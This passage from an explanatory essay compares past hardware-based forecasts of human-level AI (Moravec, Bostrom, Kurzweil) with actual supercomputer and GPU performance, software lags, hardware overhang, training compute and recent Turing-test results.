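| 5 | 10% | 13% | 17% |
| 10 | 18% | 34% | 64% |
| 15 | 26% | 63% | over 99% |
| 20 | 33% | 89% | over 99% |
| Median discovery | 35th year | 13th year | 9th year |

In the middle case, there is about an 80% chance that the lag is between 4 and 20 years. A forecaster who believed this might reasonably give 13 years as a single estimate, but a lag of 5 or 20 years wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong. The lag could also be negative. If the same rule applied before the hardware date, the yearly chance of somebody finding the software was 1% five years earlier and 0.5% ten years earlier, and the total chance over those ten years was about 10%.

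How informative a hardware date is depends on how strongly hardware affects the chance of developing the software in a given year. The stronger the effect, the narrower the range of likely dates for human-level AI, until the forecast looks much like one with a fixed delay. If hardware has no effect, the hardware date is no more informative than any other year.

The brain estimate affects this calculation only through the 2% chance assigned to the year in which computers match the brain, and that number is invented. If it were 0.2%, the median in the middle case would move from the 13th year to the 29th. A weaker form of Yudkowsky's objection therefore still holds. A forecaster can infer from the hardware trend that the chance is rising, but needs some other reason to think it is already substantial.

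Some forecasters have used a yearly chance of success without estimating the brain's computing power. The "semi-informative priors" method treats AI research as a series of attempts, each with some chance of success. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, it gave transformative AI a probability of 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100, or roughly 0.5% a year at first and 0.2% a year later. The yearly chance falls because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. The forecaster in the invented example knows how hard the problem is, but a real forecaster would have to lower the yearly chance as failures accumulate.

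### Hardware overhang

The length of the lag also affects how suddenly AI arrives. While researchers look for the software, computers keep getting cheaper, which builds up a hardware overhang. With a ten-year lag and an 18-month doubling time, the computing power that a dollar buys grows by a factor of 2^(10/1.5), or about a hundred, so a budget that could just have run one AI on the hardware date can run about a hundred when the software is ready.

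Shulman and Sandberg used this idea to connect when human-level AI arrives with how abrupt the change is. As Sandberg explains it, if the software comes easily, the first AI will arrive when it only just fits on the largest computer its developers can afford. They will have no spare machines for more copies, so the number of AIs will grow only as fast as hardware improves. If the software is hard to find, AI will arrive later, when its developers can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions. He concludes that people who are pessimistic about software should expect a late but sharp change, and that it is hard to argue consistently for a late, smooth one.

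Salamon (2011) argues that if software is the bottleneck, the first human-level AIs may be able to think much faster than people.

The surplus grows much faster than the lag. In the middle case of the invented example, a 4-year lag leaves 6 times the computing power first needed, and a 20-year lag leaves about 10,000 times. A forecaster who is unsure of the lag by a factor of five is therefore unsure of the surplus by a factor of more than a thousand.

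But a hundred times the hardware doesn't necessarily produce a hundred times the progress. Sandberg's doubt that extra researchers can speed up invention should also apply to copies of an AI researcher. Faster copies would help more, but they would still wait for some experiments. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in abilities such as chess, Go and weather prediction. This is a good reason to doubt that a larger version of the first AI would be vastly more intelligent. It is a weaker reason to doubt the value of running many copies, since a hundred copies can do a hundred separate jobs.

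### Whether training uses up the surplus

Developers can now use extra computing power immediately to train larger models, whereas the overhang argument assumes that it goes unused until someone finds the right idea. If human-level AI depends mainly on the size of the training run, they will build it almost as soon as they can afford a large enough run, before years of falling prices can create a surplus of computing power.

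This objection is strong if "overhang" means spare capacity for training. *Taboo “compute overhang”* says that researchers use the term in several incompatible ways, and suggests that it should mean how far developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. A company already using all its computing power on one run would have no overhang in that sense. But companies also use computing power for experiments and for serving customers, and they could move some of it to a larger run.

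Training leaves a different surplus of computing power, because it takes so much more than running the finished model. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days would take nearly 12,000 brain-scale computers, which could then run one copy each, even if there was no software lag. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* quotes a larger estimate from Karnofsky, that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

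Both estimates depend on each copy needing little computation to run. If longer reasoning means each copy needs a hundred times more computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Ord therefore expects that a rapid shift towards using computation to run models would reduce the impact of the first human-level ones.

Existing capacity is large. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the amount of text that OpenAI's models process in a day with the amount a person reads, thinks and writes. It estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of about 7 million workers, counting only tasks that AI could already do.

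Some people used to argue that developers should advance AI quickly to avoid an overhang, since the first powerful systems would then need most of the world's computers and change would be gradual. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book. They argue that even an AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might discover much more efficient algorithms, and so create an overhang after it arrived. Human researchers are already reducing the computation needed to run a model of fixed ability. If it keeps falling threefold a year, the same chips will be able to run a hundred times as many copies in a little over four years.

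## How the dated lags compare with what happened

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all gave hardware dates that have passed or are close, so a reader can check them against real machines and prices. Their software lags are harder to check because the reader must also decide which achievement counts as human-level AI.

### When the hardware arrived

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark in which they solve a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The number of bits, or binary digits, that a computer keeps for each number is called the precision. Chips can do many more operations per second at lower precision, and AI programs often work well with 16 bits or fewer. Recent chips therefore look much faster than older supercomputers if a forecaster compares their speeds without checking the precision.

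TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) reports that IBM's BlueGene/L reached 1.37 × 10¹⁴ operations per second after doubling in size in six months. It was the first machine to exceed Moravec's estimate for the brain, and TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) notes that no other system had passed 10¹⁴.

The date when supercomputers reached 10¹⁷ depends on whether the speed is measured or theoretical. China's TaihuLight, which led the TOP500 list in 2016 and 2017, ran Linpack at 9.3 × 10¹⁶. The Next Platform gives this as 74.2% of its theoretical peak, so the peak was about 1.25 × 10¹⁷. Summit was the first machine to exceed 10¹⁷ on Linpack, with 1.22 × 10¹⁷ in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018).

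| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: supercomputer, 10¹⁴ | about 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom: supercomputer, 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Kurzweil: supercomputer, 10¹⁶ | about 2010 | 2011 |
| Bostrom: supercomputer, 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec: $1,000, 10¹⁴ | before 2030 | 2025 or earlier in 16-bit arithmetic |
| Kurzweil: $1,000, 10¹⁶ | 2020–2025 | not yet |

The supercomputer forecasts were very accurate. The record speed doubled about every 14 months from 1997, Bostrom's starting point, to 2005, and every 16 months from then until 2018, both within the range he assumed. Since then, doubling has taken almost two years. The current leader, China's LineShine, performs 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

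Moravec was too cautious in 1988 when he forecast that $10 million would buy 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. He later reported that Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

### What $1,000 buys

The dates for a $1,000 computer depend much more on numerical precision. The RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, went on sale in 2025. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 21,760 cores that run at up to 2.41 billion cycles per second. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, for a total of about 10¹⁴ operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic.

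NVIDIA also advertises 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second. That figure is for 4-bit arithmetic in which half the numbers are zero, so the card can skip half the work. Without that shortcut, and if speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, the card performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second.

The launch price was $2,000, but Gizmodo found some models selling for close to $5,000 because of a shortage of memory chips. The Next Web reports an Asus version listed at $4,982.

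| Precision | Whole card | Per $1,000 at launch | Per $1,000 at $5,000 a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹³ |
| 4-bit, as advertised | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |

In 16-bit arithmetic, $1,000 was therefore enough to buy Moravec's 10¹⁴ by 2025 at the latest, and probably some years earlier, because older gaming cards were also much cheaper than data-centre chips. In 32-bit arithmetic, this card reached only about half that speed when it launched. In 2025, $1,000 could buy Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵, only by the advertised 4-bit figure, and it could not buy Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ at any precision. These prices exclude the rest of the computer.

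At its higher price, the same card no longer gives 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic for $1,000, or 10¹⁵ in 4-bit. The formula for hardware dates assumes that prices fall steadily, so it doesn't allow for a price rise that puts a threshold out of reach again.

None of the brain estimates settles which precision to use. Bostrom's high estimate comes closest, because it assumes that each signal between neurons carries about 5 bits and counts this as five operations. A chip that handles an 8-bit number in one operation would need only a fifth as many operations. This is a reason to take low-precision speeds seriously, although the advertised speed still depends on many of the numbers being zero.

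### Short conversations

Turing's standard was the easiest to meet. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges exchanged messages with a person and an AI model at the same time for five minutes and then said which was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Jones and Bergen first reported these results in 2025.

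Both models were told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. Even that would satisfy Turing's prediction, which required a machine to fool an average judge 30% of the time. But ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, won 23%, so reaching Turing's threshold isn't much evidence of intelligence. A 50% threshold is more demanding, since a judge who is fooled that often does no better than guessing. Turing's date of about 2000 was some 25 years too early by either threshold.

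Longer tests have given similar results. In 15-minute games, judges chose GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time, and ELIZA's rate fell to 17%. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish with no time limit. They expected GPT-5.2 to do worse in a language with less training text. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided.

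The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each and had to answer someone else's questions at the same time. The sample is also small, so judges who could identify the human 60% of the time would quite often produce a result like this by chance.

No computer has passed the Turing test under the stricter rules of Kurzweil's bet, which require two-hour interviews. Jones and Bergen think that tests of an hour or more, or judges with expertise in AI or psychology, might reveal differences that their experiments missed.

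### Professional work, mathematics and physical jobs

AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the start of 2026, in METR's tests, they were only approaching tasks that take a full day, so 2026 is a reasonable arrival date for this standard. The standard covers tasks with a clear goal, and a system that meets it can't necessarily replace someone in a job that changes over years.

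General-purpose models also reached the level of research mathematics in 2026, when they settled major conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. It matters that these models were general-purpose, because the theorem prover EQP had settled a sixty-year-old conjecture in 1996, nine years before any computer reached 10¹⁴ operations per second. If one important proof were enough to count as human-level AI, the software lag would be minus nine years.

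Physical work is the furthest behind. Moravec expected robots to match or beat people at every job by 2040, and no robot yet comes close to doing the full range of work an ordinary person can. His date is still 14 years away, so this part of his forecast hasn't failed.

Moravec's robot schedule put human reasoning last, but AI systems reached research mathematics before robots could reliably tidy an unfamiliar house. This might surprise Moravec less than it surprised readers who took his schedule literally, since he thought that conscious reasoning was only the surface of human intelligence and that perception needed far more computing.

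### The realised lags

The table gives the software lag in years for each hardware threshold and standard. "Open" means that AI hasn't met the standard, and "below 0" means that AI met it before the hardware became affordable. The supercomputer date for 10¹⁵ is the year IBM's Roadrunner passed that speed.

| Hardware threshold | Hardware date | Five-minute Turing test (2025) | Day-long software tasks and research mathematics (2026) | Two-hour Turing test | Every physical job |
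|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer, 10¹⁴, 64-bit | 2005 | 20 | 21 | open | open |
| Supercomputer, 10¹⁵, 64-bit | 2008 | 17 | 18 | open | open |
| Supercomputer, 10¹⁶, 64-bit | 2011 | 14 | 15 | open | open |
| Supercomputer, 10¹⁷, 64-bit | 2018 | 7 | 8 | open | open |
| $100,000, 10¹⁵, 16-bit | 2020 or earlier | 5 or more | 6 or more | open | open |
| $1,000, 10¹⁴, 16-bit | 2025 or earlier | 0 or more | 1 or more | open | open |
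| $1,000, 10¹⁵, 4-bit | 2025, at launch price | 0 | 1 | open | open |
| $1,000, 10¹⁶, any precision | not yet | below 0 | below 0 | open | open |

Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ is useful for comparison because he made it after the older forecasts and didn't choose it to produce a date. Even with that estimate fixed, the lag to the five-minute test ranges from 17 years to zero, depending on the price and precision.

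Each forecaster did better on hardware than on the lag. Bostrom's low estimate implied a lag of seven years, from hardware in 2005 to software in 2012, but it took 20 years for a machine to pass even a short Turing test. His high estimate implied no lag, because he expected the software first, but the actual lag was seven years. Moravec's simplest model predicted AI around 2020, five years before a machine passed the short test and six before AI could do research mathematics. His slower robot schedule allowed at least ten years after a brain-scale computer cost $1,000. That wait has begun, at least if we measure performance in 16-bit arithmetic and use launch prices, but nobody knows how long it will last.

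Kurzweil's nine-year lag has not started, because $1,000 does not yet buy the hardware he thought AI would need to pass his two-hour test. If AI passes the test in 2029, as he predicted, it will probably do so before that hardware costs $1,000.

### Where the software came from

Bostrom and Kurzweil expected neuroscience to supply the software, and it didn't. The leading models are transformers that learn through backpropagation, and researchers didn't derive either method from detailed brain maps or from simulations such as Blue Brain. The basic idea of artificial neural networks did come from biology, but researchers had borrowed it decades before either forecast.

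Faster chips and better network designs overcame the slowness that had made Bostrom doubt backpropagation. He had also wondered who would supply the right answer for every output in a realistic situation. Training models to predict the next word in a text was a simple solution, because the text already contains the right answer. Developers could therefore correct a model billions of times without hiring people to supply the answers.

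Other parts of the two forecasts held up better. Bostrom was right that a fairly simple network could acquire most of its abilities from experience, although he imagined that experience coming from cameras, microphones and robot limbs. Kurzweil came closer by expecting machines to learn by reading. Companies copy a trained model to thousands of chips, much as he predicted.

In short conversations, lacking a body mostly doesn't give such a machine away. Kapor had argued that it would, because so much human knowledge comes from living in a body. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because the training text contains so many descriptions of them. In Finland, judges who relied on evidence of a body or physical surroundings did no better than chance.

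Kapor may still be right about judges who know an activity well. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers. The model's answers got the slang and the facts right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

### Whether abilities followed researchers' computers

Moravec reasoned that AI advances at the speed of the computers its researchers can use. The fastest supercomputer became about 90 times faster between 1997 and 2005, yet Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in 2005 or in 2008, which seems to count against Moravec's reasoning.

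But AI researchers didn't have those supercomputers. Moravec wrote in 2004 that they were unavailable for robotics, and that the company Seegrid was building self-navigating vehicles running on about a billion operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy. A year later BlueGene/L was more than 100,000 times faster than that, so progress on the best machine was a poor guide to what a robot designer could try.

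AI companies now have far more computing power than the laboratories at the top of the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Only 27 new systems joined the list in November 2026, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres taking the new hardware. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world has installed AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million NVIDIA H100s. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, enough for one brain by Carlsmith's estimate, so the installed chips are enough for 15 million brains.

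Bostrom allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get machines as fast as the government's best. That was sensible in 1997, but today AI companies are more likely than government laboratories to get the fastest hardware first.

AI's abilities increased greatly when its developers gained access to all this computing power, as Moravec would have expected. But this is weaker evidence for his view than it looks, because algorithms and training data improved in the same years. Developers also used some of the computing power to find the better algorithms, so even perfect records of computing power and algorithms wouldn't easily show how much each contributed.

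Robots offer a partial test, since their designers have access to the same cheap chips. By Moravec's conversion, a mouse's brain is equivalent to 10¹¹ operations per second, and $1,000 now buys hundreds of times that speed. If computing power were the only limit, mouselike robots should have been common years ago. Moravec conceded in 1998 that bigger AI systems would need far more data gathering than anyone had attempted. This need seems to have delayed robots much more than conversational AI, likely because developers can collect trillions of words from the internet but have no similar record of physical actions such as opening a jar or keeping one's balance.

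### Was $1,000 the right threshold?

Running Llama 3.1 takes much less hardware than training it did. The version that passed the Turing test has 405 billion parameters. It performs about two operations per parameter, or about 8 × 10¹¹ in total, for each word or piece of a word it produces. At ten words a second, much faster than a person types, it needs 8 × 10¹² operations per second. That is less than a tenth of Moravec's estimate for the brain and less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's.

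The US government had ordered an $85 million supercomputer for 2000 that was to perform 10¹³ operations per second. On paper, it could have run the model fast enough to hold a conversation. But Meta used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model, which would have taken the same supercomputer about 120,000 years.

This partly supports McCarthy, who thought that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for human-level AI if people knew how to program them. The computers of 2000 were fast enough for a five-minute conversation, but those of 1977 were too slow, at least for this program, since a machine performing a million operations per second would take more than nine days to produce each word. Moravec's view more accurately describes how people would find the program, because developers found it by training on hardware far more powerful than they needed to run it.

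The $1,000 threshold was therefore a poor guide to when AI would arrive. It marks when ordinary people might afford a machine of their own, but AI companies could develop the software much sooner and rent it out over the internet. Moravec doubted that anyone would spend tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He was thinking of a robot that does one person's work, whereas a company can train a model once and sell its services to millions of customers.

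A better threshold for trained systems is the amount of computation a human brain does while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in Cotra's simple lifetime calculation. GPT-3's training fell short of this threshold in 2020, and Google's PaLM passed it in 2022 with 2.5 times as much. Llama 3.1 used about 40 times the threshold in 2024. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 100 times the threshold, though the largest may have used more.

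The software lag from PaLM was three years to the five-minute Turing test and four years to research mathematics. Both are shorter than most lags in the table, but they depend just as much on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Training Llama 3.1 took as much computation as 400 human upbringings by Moravec's estimate, but less than half of one by Bostrom's high estimate.

A $1,000 computer lacks memory as well as speed. The model's parameters fill about 405 gigabytes even at 8 bits each, and an RTX 5090 holds 32 gigabytes, so storing them would take 13 cards, which cost about $65,000 at 2026 prices. Bostrom had expected speed to be the bottleneck because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. The RTX 5090 has about one byte for every 3,000 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. Turing, who set his target in storage, was right to worry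 about memory, but the model needs more than 3,000 times the billion binary digits he thought would be enough.

### How a wrong reason can give a good date

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 may be close even though two of his main reasons for it failed. One was his expectation that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations per second by about 2020. At its launch price, an RTX 5090 graphics card provided about one-fiftieth of that per $1,000 in 16-bit arithmetic. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years, the gap will not close until about 2034, even if prices return to their 2025 level.

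If a computer passes his test in 2029, his arrival date will be correct because two 14-year errors cancel. His hardware date was 14 years too early, and he predicted a software lag of nine years when the actual lag would be minus five.

This needn't be pure luck. Cheaper computing would have helped brain simulation, but it also helped developers train neural networks on text. Kurzweil could therefore be right that growing computing power would bring AI within a few decades, but wrong about who would use it and how. Because computing power grows exponentially, even a large mistake about hardware changes the predicted date relatively little. Mistakes can also cancel out. If companies spend a thousand times more than a forecaster assumed, and the program needs a thousand times more computing than assumed, the date stays the same.

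Forecasters can also defend a prediction by choosing which standard of human-level AI to apply. Someone who predicted it for 2025 can point to the short Turing test, and someone who predicted it for 2026 can point to mathematics. A critic can reject both claims by requiring a robot that can do a plumber's work. Kurzweil deserves credit for setting detailed rules in 2002, which makes it much harder for him or anyone else to choose a convenient standard afterwards.

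His intermediate predictions test his reasoning better than the final date does. He expected $1,000 brain-scale hardware by the early 2020s and effective models of the brain's several hundred regions by about 2025, and neither arrived. In 2025, those misses would have been good grounds for pushing his date back by many years, even though AI was passing its first Turing tests at the time.
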